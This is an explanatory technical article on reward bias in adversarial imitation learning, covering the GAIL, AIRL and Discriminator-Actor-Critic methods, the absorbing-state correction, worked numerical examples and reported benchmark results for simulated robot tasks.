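# Reward bias in adversarial imitation learning and the added objectives that correct it

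## How adversarial imitation turns a classifier into a reward

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a behaviour from recordings of an expert. It suits tasks that people can show more easily than they can score. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of driving, which is easy to record even though a formula for doing it well is very hard to write down.

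Adversarial imitation trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's. The agent receives a reward whenever the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's, and it improves by trial and error. In most experiments the expert is itself a program trained on the true score of a simulated task, so researchers can check how much of that score the imitator recovers.

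Adversarial imitation can work from a handful of recordings, but its weak point is the step from classifier to reward. The discriminator outputs a probability, and a designer has to pick a formula that turns it into a reward. The usual formulas also reward the agent for things unrelated to the expert, above all for making an episode long or short. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) identified this reward bias as one of two faults in the whole family of methods, along with the enormous amount of practice the agent needs.

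### States, returns and occupancy

Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of adversarial imitation, treats a task as a series of steps. At step t, the agent is in a state s (for a simulated walking robot, the positions and speeds of its joints) and takes an action a (the forces on those joints). The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward r. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode runs from a starting state to an ending condition, such as a fall or a time limit.

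The agent's aim is to maximise its expected return, the discounted sum of rewards over the episode:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At the common value of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 per cent as much as an immediate one.

An imitator has no reward r, only demonstrations, which are recorded states and actions. The simplest way to use them is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. But a small error takes the agent to a state that the recordings do not contain, where the next error is likely to be larger. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour, then trains an agent on it. Many such algorithms have to solve a full reinforcement learning problem repeatedly inside an outer loop, which takes a great deal of computation.

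Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found a way round both problems by comparing behaviours through their occupancy measures. The occupancy measure of a policy records how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

If a policy visits a pair only at steps 0 and 2 of every episode, the occupancy of that pair is 1 + γ², or about 1.98 at γ = 0.99. In an infinite episode, the occupancies of all pairs sum to 1/(1−γ), which is 100 for the same γ. Many papers multiply ρ by 1−γ to make it a probability distribution.

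The occupancy measure is the right object to match for two reasons. A policy's expected return under any reward is the sum of ρ_π(s,a)·r(s,a) over all state-action pairs, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same expected return under the true reward, even though that reward is unknown. Each occupancy measure also belongs to exactly one policy, so an agent that matches the expert's occupancy measure has learned the expert's policy.

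The practical gain seems to come from matching the states the expert visits as well as the actions it takes there. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, trained a simulated four-legged robot from four demonstrations. Behavioural cloning reached an average score of 82, and an adversarial method reached 6,024. With 32 demonstrations, the scores were 147 and 5,984. Each score averages only three training runs, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter.

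### The GAIL loop

Ho and Ermon's algorithm, GAIL, borrows its structure from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Write D(s,a) for the discriminator's probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and store the state-action pairs it produces.
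2. Train the discriminator on these pairs and on the demonstrations, raising the average of ln D over the expert's pairs plus the average of ln(1−D) over the agent's.
3. Convert D into a reward for each of the agent's pairs.
4. Improve the policy on that reward with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The demonstrations stay the same during training, but the reward changes every round. As the agent improves, its behaviour becomes harder for the discriminator to distinguish from the demonstrations, and D approaches 0.5. At convergence, D is 0.5 for every state and action. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) points out that a fully trained GAIL discriminator is therefore useless as a reward for training anything else.

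In the original paper, Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, as the probability that the pair came from the agent. They train the policy to minimize the cost ln D, which is equivalent to maximizing the reward −ln(1−D) in the convention used here.

They tested the algorithm on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid walk. On the harder physics tasks it nearly always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance, whatever the number of demonstrations. It matched the expert on the humanoid, while behavioural cloning never got past 60 per cent. The exception was a reaching task, where cloning needed fewer demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues report that the algorithm can learn from as few as 200 recorded expert transitions, but that the agent may need as many as 25 million steps of its own practice.

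Step 3 has no counterpart in image generation, where a GAN improves its generator by passing gradients through the discriminator. GAIL instead turns the discriminator's output into a reward for the policy. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to maximize the sum of these rewards over an episode, and reward bias arises from that sum.

### What the ideal discriminator measures

Before choosing a formula it helps to know what D would be if training went perfectly. Take a single state-action pair, and let ρ_E and ρ_π be the shares of the expert's and the agent's behaviour that fall on it. The pair contributes

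ρ_E ln D + ρ_π ln(1−D)

to the discriminator's objective. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives ρ_E/D = ρ_π/(1−D), hence

D* = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π)  and  ln D* − ln(1−D*) = ln(ρ_E/ρ_π).

The log-odds of the ideal discriminator equal the log ratio of expert to agent occupancy. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) gives the same short proof and uses it to draw a useful distinction between estimating the ratio, which the discriminator does, and mapping it to a reward, which is done by a separate function that designers can choose. If the expert visits a pair nine times as often as the agent, D* is 0.9 and the log-odds are ln 9, or 2.197, whereas equal visits give a D* of 0.5 and log-odds of zero.

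The ratio compares a transition's share of the expert's behaviour with its share of the agent's, regardless of how much behaviour each produces. Orsini and colleagues, for example, fill every training batch with equal numbers of expert and agent transitions. If the expert finishes in 10 steps and the agent takes 1,000, the discriminator still trains on equal numbers from each, and the difference in length affects it only through the states visited in the extra steps.

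### Three formulas, three divergences

Most of the literature uses one of three reward formulas. The positive reward, −ln(1−D), comes from GAIL. The negative reward, ln D, is borrowed from common practice with GANs. The log-odds reward, ln D − ln(1−D), comes from AIRL, which Fu and colleagues designed to recover a reward that stays useful when the environment changes. Later papers, including *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (2021), use it for plain imitation.

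| Reward | Formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Divergence minimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −ln(1−D) | 0.105 | 0.693 | 2.303 | Jensen–Shannon |
| Negative | ln D | −2.303 | −0.693 | −0.105 | Softened reverse KL |
| Log-odds | ln D − ln(1−D) | −2.197 | 0 | 2.197 | Reverse KL |

All three rewards rise with D, so they favour behaviour that looks more like the expert's, but they weigh mismatches differently. The last column expresses this difference as a divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they coincide. The basic one here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q), the average of ln(p/q) over samples from p.

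With an ideal discriminator, the log-odds reward is ln(ρ_E/ρ_π), and its average over the agent's own behaviour is exactly −KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E). KL(ρ_π‖ρ_E) is called the "reverse" KL divergence because of the order of its arguments. It is infinite if the agent ever does something the expert never does, but it penalises the agent much less for leaving out things the expert does.

For the positive reward, −ln(1−D), let m be the even mixture of the two distributions, ½ρ_E + ½ρ_π. Ho and Ermon write the Jensen–Shannon divergence as KL(ρ_π‖m) + KL(ρ_E‖m). Its derivative with respect to the agent's occupancy of one pair is ln(1−D) + ln 2, so shifting occupancy towards pairs with a high reward lowers the divergence. The divergence is symmetric and bounded, so no single mistake can make it infinite. Ho and Ermon's full objective also subtracts a term that favours randomness in the policy, though they set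 that term to zero in their experiments on every task but one. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the full objective in the same form.

The divergence behind the negative reward is KL(m‖ρ_E). It had no name until *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues, 2020) derived it and called it the softened reverse KL. The paper is about image generators, but its argument involves only two distributions and an ideal discriminator, so it also applies to imitation learning. Like the reverse KL, the softened version penalizes straying from the expert far more than failing to cover everything the expert does.

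Their paper also gives a reason to replace the positive reward. Early in training, the agent's behaviour hardly overlaps with the expert's, so D is close to zero almost everywhere and the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays near its maximum whatever the agent does. With respect to the log-odds, the positive reward has slope D and the negative reward has slope 1−D. At D = 0.1, a small increase in the log-odds therefore changes the negative reward nine times as much as the positive one.

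The term "GAIL reward" refers to different formulas in different papers. Ghasemipour and colleagues write it as ln D, where D is the expert's probability, and associate it with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. By the derivation above, however, ln D corresponds to the softened reverse KL, and both Orsini and colleagues and Chirra and colleagues assign −ln(1−D) to GAIL. To interpret a claim that "the GAIL reward" encourages or discourages something, a reader has to know which formula the experiment used. There are also newer reward formulas, including one that a language model found by automated search.

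### What a constant per step does

Suppose a reward formula includes a constant c at every step, regardless of what the agent does. Over an episode of T steps it adds

c + cγ + … + cγᵀ⁻¹ = c(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ)

to the return. If every episode lasts the same number of steps, every policy receives the same addition and the ranking of policies stays as it was. The constant is then harmless. If the agent's behaviour affects when the episode ends, the addition depends on T, and T has become something the agent can work on.

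With γ = 0.99 and a discriminator that has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for everything, the positive reward is 0.693 per step. This gives a discounted return of 6.6 for an episode of 10 steps and 69.3 for one of 1,000, so the agent can increase its return tenfold by prolonging the episode, without resembling the expert any more closely. The table gives these returns for all three formulas, and also for a discriminator that easily recognises the agent and outputs 0.1 at every step.

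| D at every step | Steps | Positive | Negative | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 6.6 | −6.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 69.3 | −69.3 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 | −22.0 | −21.0 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 10.5 | −230.2 | −219.7 |

Under the positive reward, longer episodes earn more in both cases. 1,000 steps of behaviour that the discriminator easily recognises as the agent's (10.5) earn more than 10 steps of behaviour it cannot tell from the expert's (6.6). With D held at these values, the easily recognised behaviour needs about 99 steps to match the return from those 10. Under the negative reward, shorter episodes always earn more, so an agent that is imitating poorly does best by ending the episode.

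The log-odds reward looks neutral in the first two rows but is clearly biased in the last two. Its sign isn't fixed, so its bias depends on how training is going. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that an untrained policy is easy to spot at the start of training, so the log-odds are negative and agents commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) uses the term survival bias for a reward that encourages the agent to prolong the episode, and termination bias for one that encourages it to end the episode. Whether either bias does harm depends on whether the episode ends in success or failure. The documentation of imitation, a software library for these methods, contrasts two standard tasks. In MountainCar, the episode ends in success when a car reaches the top of a hill, so survival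 bias works against the agent. In CartPole, the episode ends in failure when a pole falls over, so survival bias teaches the agent to keep the pole up whether or not the discriminator has learned anything. A researcher who looks only at the CartPole score will attribute it to imitation. According to *imitation* (2022), the paper that introduced the library, episodes of variable length have confounded earlier evaluations.

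The divergence results don't rule out this problem because they assume conditions that exclude it. Ghasemipour and colleagues state in an appendix that maximising the sum of rewards over an episode can be replaced by maximising the average reward under the occupancy measure if all episodes have the same length T, or in the infinite-horizon discounted case. Without discounting, the expected sum is the mean episode length times the average reward per step. When every episode has length T, only the average reward can vary. When lengths differ, an agent can raise the sum by changing either factor, but the divergence accounts only for the average reward.

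Dropping a constant in the derivation of GAIL's reward introduces the bias. Chirra and colleagues derive the reward from the Jensen–Shannon divergence and get ln ½(1 + ρ_E/ρ_π), which is zero where agent and expert agree. They then drop the additive constant, as is usual, which leaves −ln(1−D). This raises the reward by ln 2, or 0.693, at every step, which is exactly the value of the positive reward at D = 0.5. The omission is legitimate when all episodes have the same length, but when lengths vary, the added ln 2 acts as a survival bonus. The bonus does not fade as the agent improves, because the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere even for a perfect imitator.

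Adding a constant to the reward can change the agent's behavior only because the steps after the episode ends count as zero. That zero results from ending the sum of rewards there and isn't based on the expert's behavior. Kostrikov and colleagues make it explicit by adding an absorbing state, an artificial state that the agent enters at the end of the episode and never leaves. They then correct the bias by learning a reward for that state.

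### Where reward bias comes from

The combination of the reward's sign and episode length is the best understood source of reward bias, and the only one that can be identified by arithmetic alone. It would remain even with unlimited demonstrations and a perfect discriminator. Two other sources are in the data, and a better reward formula does not remove them.

One problem is a shortage of demonstrations. The ideal discriminator compares true occupancy measures, but a real one trains on a sample. Ho and Ermon note that in a large environment, the expert occupancy estimated from a finite set of recordings is exactly zero for most state-action pairs, so matching it exactly would forbid the agent every pair the recordings miss. Experimenters commonly shrink the sample further to make the task harder, keeping only every twentieth step of each demonstration, which leaves about 50 pairs per trajectory,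 or 200 from four trajectories. A network of moderate size can memorise 200 points, and it will then give a low D to expert-like behaviour that falls between two recorded moments. Orsini and colleagues warn that the recorded transitions themselves can also receive undeservedly high rewards. The reward formula affects how much a low D matters, because as D approaches zero, the positive reward goes to zero while the negative and log-odds rewards fall without limit. More recordings reduce the problem, as do constraints that stop the discriminator from memorising.

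When an irrelevant feature distinguishes the expert from the agent, more recordings do not help, because every new recording has the same feature. The closest documented case comes from Orsini and colleagues, who used recordings of people controlling a simulated five-fingered hand to open a door and hammer a nail. People pause to think before they act, and they could stop recording whenever they considered the task done, while the agent always had to produce exactly 200 steps. Hesitation and tempo therefore distinguish the human from the agent, though they have little to do with either task. The discriminator needed stronger constraints on human data than on recordings of trained programs, and results on the door task improved when it saw only states and not the expert's actions. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a discriminator overfits more easily to human idiosyncrasies. They infer this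 from which changes helped, since they did not isolate the features responsible, and the evidence comes from two tasks.

### Mutual information

Several of the proposed corrections rely on a quantity from information theory that measures how strongly one thing marks another. The entropy H(X) of a variable X is the uncertainty about its value, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once Y is known. The mutual information between them is the difference:

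I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

It is zero when the two are independent and never negative.

Suppose the discriminator trains on camera images, half from the expert and half from the agent. A lamp in the room happens to be on in 90 per cent of the expert's images and 10 per cent of the agent's. Let X be the source of an image and Y the state of the lamp. The two sources are equally likely, so H(X) is 1 bit. Knowing the lamp's state makes one source nine times as likely as the other, which reduces the uncertainty to H(X|Y) = 0.469 bits. The mutual information I(X;Y) is therefore 0.531 bits, a little over half of the original uncertainty about the source.

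The lamp also determines the reward. A discriminator that relied on the lamp alone would output 0.9 when it is on and 0.1 when it is off. If the agent can reach the switch, turning on the lamp raises its positive reward from 0.105 to 2.303 per step. If it cannot, it receives a log-odds reward of −2.197 on nine steps out of ten, no matter how well it imitates. The average reward is then well below zero, which gives the agent an incentive to end the episode early. An irrelevant feature can therefore produce termination bias even under the log-odds reward, the only one of the three formulas without a fixed sign.

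Mutual information also describes the whole adversarial game. If X is the source of a state-action pair, with expert and agent equally likely, and Y is the pair itself, then I(X;Y) is half the Jensen–Shannon divergence as Ho and Ermon define it. GAIL therefore reduces the information that behaviour carries about who produced it. Its objective does not distinguish information about skill from information about unrelated details, such as lamps.

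Outside such toy cases the entropies are too hard to compute directly, and researchers estimate mutual information with a neural network. *Cross Domain Robot Imitation with Invariant Representation* (2021), which needs the estimate in order to learn a description of behaviour that carries over from one robot to another, uses the identity

I(X;Y) = max over T of { E[T(x,y)] − ln E[exp T(x,y′)] }

T is any function that scores a pair. The first average runs over pairs that occurred together, the second over pairs matched at random. Training T amounts to teaching a network to score real pairs above shuffled ones, which is close to what a discriminator does. With unlimited data, any T gives a value at or below the true information, so a poorly trained network underestimates it. With few samples, the network can memorise them and overestimate the information, much as a discriminator can memorise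 200 recorded transitions.

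## Discriminator-Actor-Critic and the reward for ending an episode

The zero reward assigned after an episode ends is the easiest source of reward bias to correct, because the correction needs no new demonstrations. Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), by Kostrikov and colleagues, replaces this zero with a reward that the discriminator learns. DAC also reuses past experience so that the agent needs less interaction with the environment. The two changes are independent, but the paper's main benchmark runs include both, so it takes some care to tell which one produced a given result.

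### A three-state example

Kostrikov and colleagues demonstrate the bias on a task small enough to work out by hand. It has two states, s₁ and s₂, and a goal that ends the episode. From s₁ the agent can only move to s₂. From s₂ it can move to the goal or back to s₁. The expert takes the direct route, s₁ → s₂ → goal. Suppose the agent goes back once before finishing, so its route is s₁ → s₂ → s₁ → s₂ → goal.

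The expert's episode has two moves, so each makes up half of the expert's data. Of the four moves in the agent's episode, two are s₁ → s₂, one is the step back and one is the step to the goal. The ideal discriminator D therefore outputs ½ / (½ + ½) = 1/2 for s₁ → s₂ and ½ / (½ + ¼) = 2/3 for the step to the goal. The expert never steps back, so D is zero for that step.

| Move | Share of expert's data | Share of agent's data | D | Positive reward |
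|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ → s₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| s₂ → s₁ | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| s₂ → goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.099 |

With γ = 0.99, the two routes have these returns:

Expert: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78

Detour: 0.693 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44

The detour earns 37 per cent more than the behaviour it is supposed to copy. The discriminator correctly gives the step back a reward of zero, but stepping back lets the agent collect the reward for s₁ → s₂ a second time, and the only drawback is that it reaches the goal two steps later. The paper gives the two rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. With these values the returns are 0.77 and 1.06, and the detour still earns 37 per cent more because changing the base multiplies every reward by the same constant.

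The expert's route has the higher return only if

r(s₁ → s₂) < (1 − γ²)/γ · r(s₂ → goal)

At γ = 0.99 the factor on the right is about 0.02, so the first move would have to earn less than about 2 per cent of what the last move earns, but it earns 63 per cent. With these rewards, the direct route is better only when γ is below about 0.73. At that discount factor, a reward ten steps away counts for about 4 per cent of its value. The problem also arises on longer routes. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* considers an expert path of any length and an idealised discriminator that gives a fixed reward for every expert action and nothing for any other. In that setting, an agent that stops one move short of the goal and loops there forever does better than the expert once γ exceeds 0.618.

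Further training doesn't fix this, even though the discriminator keeps learning from the agent's latest behaviour. When an agent already copies the expert exactly, D is 0.5 for both expert moves, so each earns 0.693 and the direct route returns 1.38. If the discriminator still gives the step back a D near zero, the detour returns 2.05. The next policy update therefore pulls the agent away from the expert, so training can't settle at perfect imitation.

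Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, turned the example into two diagnostic tests. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until the tenth step or move to a third state and end the episode. In the first test, every state has a reward of +1, so the best policy is to keep going. In the second, every state has a reward of −1, so the best policy is to stop as soon as possible. The demonstrations contained 500,000 steps from an optimal expert, and the agent trained for the same number of steps, so a shortage of data cannot explain a failure.

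Over 15 training runs, two public implementations of GAIL matched the expert on the first test and did worse than random behaviour on the second. A third implementation did the opposite. Each of the three would have appeared to work if evaluated only on the test where it matched the expert.

### Learning a reward for the end

DAC changes what happens after the last step of an episode. The procedure has four parts:

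1. Every state gets one extra entry, an indicator, which is 0 for ordinary states. The absorbing state has an indicator of 1 and zeros in all its other entries.
2. When an episode reaches a real ending, the algorithm redirects its last transition to the absorbing state and appends one transition from the absorbing state to itself. It does this to the demonstrations and to the agent's own episodes. An episode that stops only because it ran out of time stays as it was.
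3. The discriminator trains on the added transitions along with all the others. It therefore outputs a D for the absorbing state, and the reward formula converts this into a reward r(s_a).
4. The return from the final step T includes that reward for ever after.

In standard GAIL the return from the final step is just r(s_T, a_T). In DAC it is

R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + Σ γ^(t−T) r(s_a), summed over t = T+1, T+2, …

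DAC's reinforcement learning algorithm can estimate this infinite sum without running an endless episode. It trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the return that follows each state and action. The critic learns from single transitions, treating the value of a state-action pair as its reward plus γ times the value of what comes next. Learning from its own estimate of the next value is called bootstrapping. The absorbing state leads only to itself, so Q(s_a) = r(s_a) + γQ(s_a), and the solution is r(s_a)/(1−γ), or 100 times the reward when γ is 0.99. The appended transition from the absorbing state to itself lets the critic learn this value.

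The demonstrations now determine whether ending an episode is attractive. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learned reward for the absorbing state tends to be low in tasks where the agent has to stay alive and high in tasks where it has to finish quickly. An expert that walks without falling never enters the absorbing state, so the discriminator learns to associate that state with the agent, whereas an expert that reaches for an object enters it at the end of every episode.

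The absorbing state also removes the advantage that an untrained discriminator gives to longer or shorter episodes. If D is 0.5 in every state, including the absorbing one, the positive reward gives every policy a return of 69.3, whether its episodes last 10 steps or 1,000. If D is 0.1 everywhere, the log-odds reward gives every policy a return of −219.7, so an agent can no longer avoid the penalty by falling over at once.

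The DAC paper uses inconsistent sign conventions for D, which matters to anyone implementing the method from it. The printed training objective makes D high for the agent's behaviour, but in the reward formulas and the three-state example, D is the probability that the behaviour is the expert's.

### The three-state example with an absorbing state

Kostrikov and colleagues do not rework their example with the remedy applied, but the calculation is short. Every trajectory now continues forever, so discounted occupancies can replace the simple shares. The expert makes its first move at step 0 and its second at step 1, and is in the absorbing state from step 2 onwards, so its occupancies are 1, γ and γ²/(1−γ). The agent that takes the detour reaches the absorbing state two steps later, so its occupancy of that state is γ⁴/(1−γ).

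| Move | Expert's occupancy | Detour's occupancy | D | Positive reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ → s₂ | 1.00 | 1.98 | 0.336 | 0.409 |
| s₂ → s₁ | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| s₂ → goal | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.505 | 0.703 |
| Absorbing state | 98.01 | 96.06 | 0.505 | 0.703 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | | |

A return is the sum of occupancy times reward:

Expert: 1.00 × 0.409 + 0.99 × 0.703 + 98.01 × 0.703 = 70.0

Detour: 1.98 × 0.409 + 0.99 × 0 + 0.97 × 0.703 + 96.06 × 0.703 = 69.0

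The expert's route now has the higher return. Both columns add up to 100, so a constant added to every reward raises both returns equally, and the agent can't gain by changing how long it takes. The returns differ only because the routes contain different moves. Perfect imitation has also become stable. When the agent copies the expert exactly, D is 0.5 along the whole route, the expert's return is 69.3, and taking one step back would reduce it to 68.6.

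This calculation differs slightly from DAC, which stores one absorbing transition per episode and does not discount the data it gives the discriminator. Under DAC's method, the expert has three equally common transitions and the agent has five. Recalculating with these frequencies gives 97.7 for the expert and 96.4 for the detour, so the conclusion still holds.

With the absorbing state, however, the expert's route has a value only 1.4 per cent higher than the detour's, because that state accounts for 98 per cent of the expert's total occupancy. Without it, the detour's value was 37 per cent higher. A critic has to estimate these values quite accurately to rank the two routes correctly. The absorbing state's large share of the occupancy also causes problems when a task has several kinds of ending, good and bad, that all lead to it.

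### The closed-form version

Since the infinite sum has a simple solution, one could skip the bootstrapping and write the final return directly as

R_T = r(s_T, a_T) + γ r(s_a)/(1−γ)

Kostrikov and colleagues tried this and found it much less stable in practice. They don't explain why, but the size of the multiplier may be the cause. At γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies r(s_a) by 99. If an update to the discriminator moves D in the absorbing state from 0.5 to 0.6, the positive reward there rises by 0.22 and the target for the final step immediately rises by 22. With bootstrapping, the critic moves towards the new value over many updates, and the discriminator may move back in the meantime.

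A later method, *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023), supports this explanation. It uses the same closed form successfully without a separate discriminator, learning the critic directly with fixed target rewards for the expert's steps and the agent's. In one experiment these were +2 and −2, which puts the value of the absorbing state at +200 for the expert and −200 for the agent. Because the targets are fixed and the algorithm clips the critic's estimates to the range between these values, the multiplier has no fluctuations to amplify.

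The experiment used a simulated humanoid, which can end an episode by falling. With the closed form, the agent learned the task, and the critic valued the steps that led to a fall at about −200. When Al-Hafez and colleagues removed the absorbing-state treatment and kept the clipping, the critic valued those steps at between −2 and −6, and some training runs failed. The critic in the failed runs showed termination bias, valuing ordinary steps about as low as falling, or lower, so the agent had no reason to stay on its feet. *RAPID* (2025), which presents a planner for fast drone flight built on the same algorithm, also calculates the absorbing state's value analytically while bootstrapping everywhere else, and reports a significant improvement in stability and performance.

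### Hopper, the robot arm and AIRL

In one experiment in the DAC paper, Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper without any learning from the expert. Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling, and a fall ends the episode. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every state and action and used the positive reward without an absorbing state, so the agent received 0.693 per step whatever it did. It reached a score of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's, and outperformed behavioural cloning, which had access to the demonstrations.

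Hopper's true score includes one point for each step that the robot stays up, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. An agent could therefore score about 1,000 by standing still, and survival bias is enough to teach it to do so. The comparison put cloning at a disadvantage, because the experimenters kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration. They note that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it gets full recordings. The result still gives a baseline for other Hopper scores, since the first 1,000 points may not reflect any imitation.

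The second set of experiments used tasks where survival bias is harmful. A simulated Kuka robot arm stood at a table with three blocks. In one task it had to reach a given block in as few steps as possible, and in the other it had to push one block next to another. People gave the demonstrations by steering the gripper with a hand controller while wearing a virtual-reality headset, so the demonstrations were noisier than recordings of a trained program and sometimes suboptimal. With 600 full demonstrations, an agent that used the positive reward and no absorbing state failed completely, while DAC learned the tasks quickly.

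A lack of data is unlikely to have caused that failure, since 600 demonstrations is a large number. But the absorbing state may not be the only difference between the two agents. The pseudocode for DAC uses the log-odds reward, and the agent that failed used the positive one. If the Kuka runs followed the pseudocode, the change of reward could explain some of the improvement, because a log-odds reward can penalise delay even without the absorbing state.

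In a better-controlled test, Kostrikov and colleagues combined AIRL's discriminator, which produces the log-odds reward, with DAC's reinforcement learning algorithm, and ran the combination with and without a learned reward for the absorbing state. They found that the log-odds reward needs the absorbing state too, as its termination bias early in training would suggest.

In an early replication attempt, *Submission for issue #63*, vluzko (2019) rewrote DAC from the pseudocode for a reproducibility challenge and, according to one reviewer, matched the published performance on two of four walking tasks. The same reviewer wrote that the replication had shown the DAC paper's claim about reward functions to be invalid and that the corresponding figure could not be reproduced. Another reviewer pointed out that the replication used a single training run per task and that handling terminal states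 differently might explain some of the discrepancies. The replication is too limited to overturn the original results, which average ten runs. Tests by Freire and colleagues independently confirm that GAIL implementations carry a survival or termination bias, and Orsini and colleagues later examined the absorbing state on a far larger scale.

### Bias and sample efficiency

DAC's best-known result is that it needs, on average, about a tenth as many interactions with the environment as GAIL. Most of that gain probably comes from reusing experience, not from correcting reward bias. GAIL normally uses an on-policy algorithm, which learns from each batch of experience and then discards it. DAC keeps all its experience in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly with TD3, an off-policy algorithm. Each time DAC samples a transition from the buffer, it recalculates the reward with the latest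 discriminator.

The discriminator trains from the same buffer, so it compares the expert with a mixture of every policy the agent has had so far. In principle, each stored transition should be weighted by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability in the buffer. Kostrikov and colleagues considered these ratios hard to estimate and likely to make training noisy, so they left the weights out and found that the algorithm still worked well.

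In the walking tasks, with four demonstrations, DAC outperformed GAIL on every task within a million steps of practice. The absorbing state can't explain much of this. Al-Hafez and colleagues observe that episodes of one task, the four-legged robot Ant, almost always run to the time limit, so there are few early endings to correct. On the tasks where the robot can fall, survival bias helps GAIL, because those tasks mostly require staying upright. DAC also differs from the GAIL baseline by penalising steep changes in the discriminator's output.

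*Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2020) isolated the effect of removing the bias by adding the absorbing state to on-policy GAIL and changing nothing else in the algorithm. The test was Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. The game was altered so that only a successful landing ended an episode, which gives an agent with a positive reward an incentive to stay in the air. The ten demonstrations came from a person who averaged 254 points. GAIL scored −7 without the absorbing state and 110 with it. A variant that uses D as its reward, which is also never negative, rose from 4 to 186.

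The absorbing state alone greatly improved both agents' scores, but neither agent reached the expert's level. Scores also varied widely over the 50 test episodes, with a standard deviation of 119 for GAIL, which suggests that many landings still failed. In the ordinary version of the game, where a crash also ends the episode, GAIL scored 258 without the absorbing state and 271 with it. The absorbing state made little difference here because survival bias already encouraged the agent to avoid crashing.

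*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* reports a similar test, comparing GAIL with an on-policy version of DAC on small grid tasks. In the two tasks where reaching the goal was the only ending, GAIL with the positive reward succeeded in 3 per cent and 0 per cent of episodes, while on-policy DAC succeeded in 100 per cent and 83 per cent. On-policy DAC learned more slowly than GAIL did with the other reward formulas, possibly because it had an extra reward to learn. The difference in speed is uncertain because each method had only three training runs, but it is the opposite of DAC's headline result. Correcting the bias may increase the amount of practice needed, though the replay buffer in full DAC reduces it by more.

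### What the method requires of the environment

The same paper objects that DAC has to add a state to the environment, which may be impossible when researchers can use a simulator or a real robot only through a fixed interface. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) makes the same complaint about the wrapper code that DAC's implementation puts around the environment. DAC's pseudocode suggests that the environment can stay as it is. After an episode finishes, the algorithm rewrites the last transition and appends one more before the data goes into the replay buffer, so the agent never has to act in the absorbing state. The environment only has to report that an episode has ended, which any environment with episodes must do in some form.

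Both papers also object that DAC turns a finite task into an infinite one, but this change removes the bias because it gives every policy the same total occupancy. In ordinary implementations, total occupancy differs between policies because they stop the sum when the episode ends.

For this reason, some researchers see the problem as a programming error rather than a fault in adversarial imitation. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods & Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), a blog post about the paper's first version, reports that a reviewer attributed the problem to incorrect implementations of the task. Kostrikov and colleagues largely agree in the abstract of the published version, where they blame the way standard environments handle absorbing states. On this view, if a new reward formula outperforms uncorrected GAIL in an experiment, the programming error may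 explain part of the difference.

Wang and colleagues raise a stronger objection, which is that DAC needs the time limit to tell a real ending from an episode that ran out of time. Suppose an expert walks for 1,000 steps, the recording stops, and the algorithm mistakes this for a real ending. The discriminator then learns that experts enter the absorbing state. An agent that falls after 20 steps enters the same state and collects the same reward, so the correction makes falling more attractive.

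In a simulator, it is usually possible to tell whether an episode really ended or only timed out. An off-policy critic needs this information anyway, because the value of the next state should count after a time-out but ordinarily not after a real ending. Recordings of people are harder to label. If someone stops recording once the job looks finished, the data may not show whether the episode ended or only the recording did, and a researcher has to decide which before training starts.

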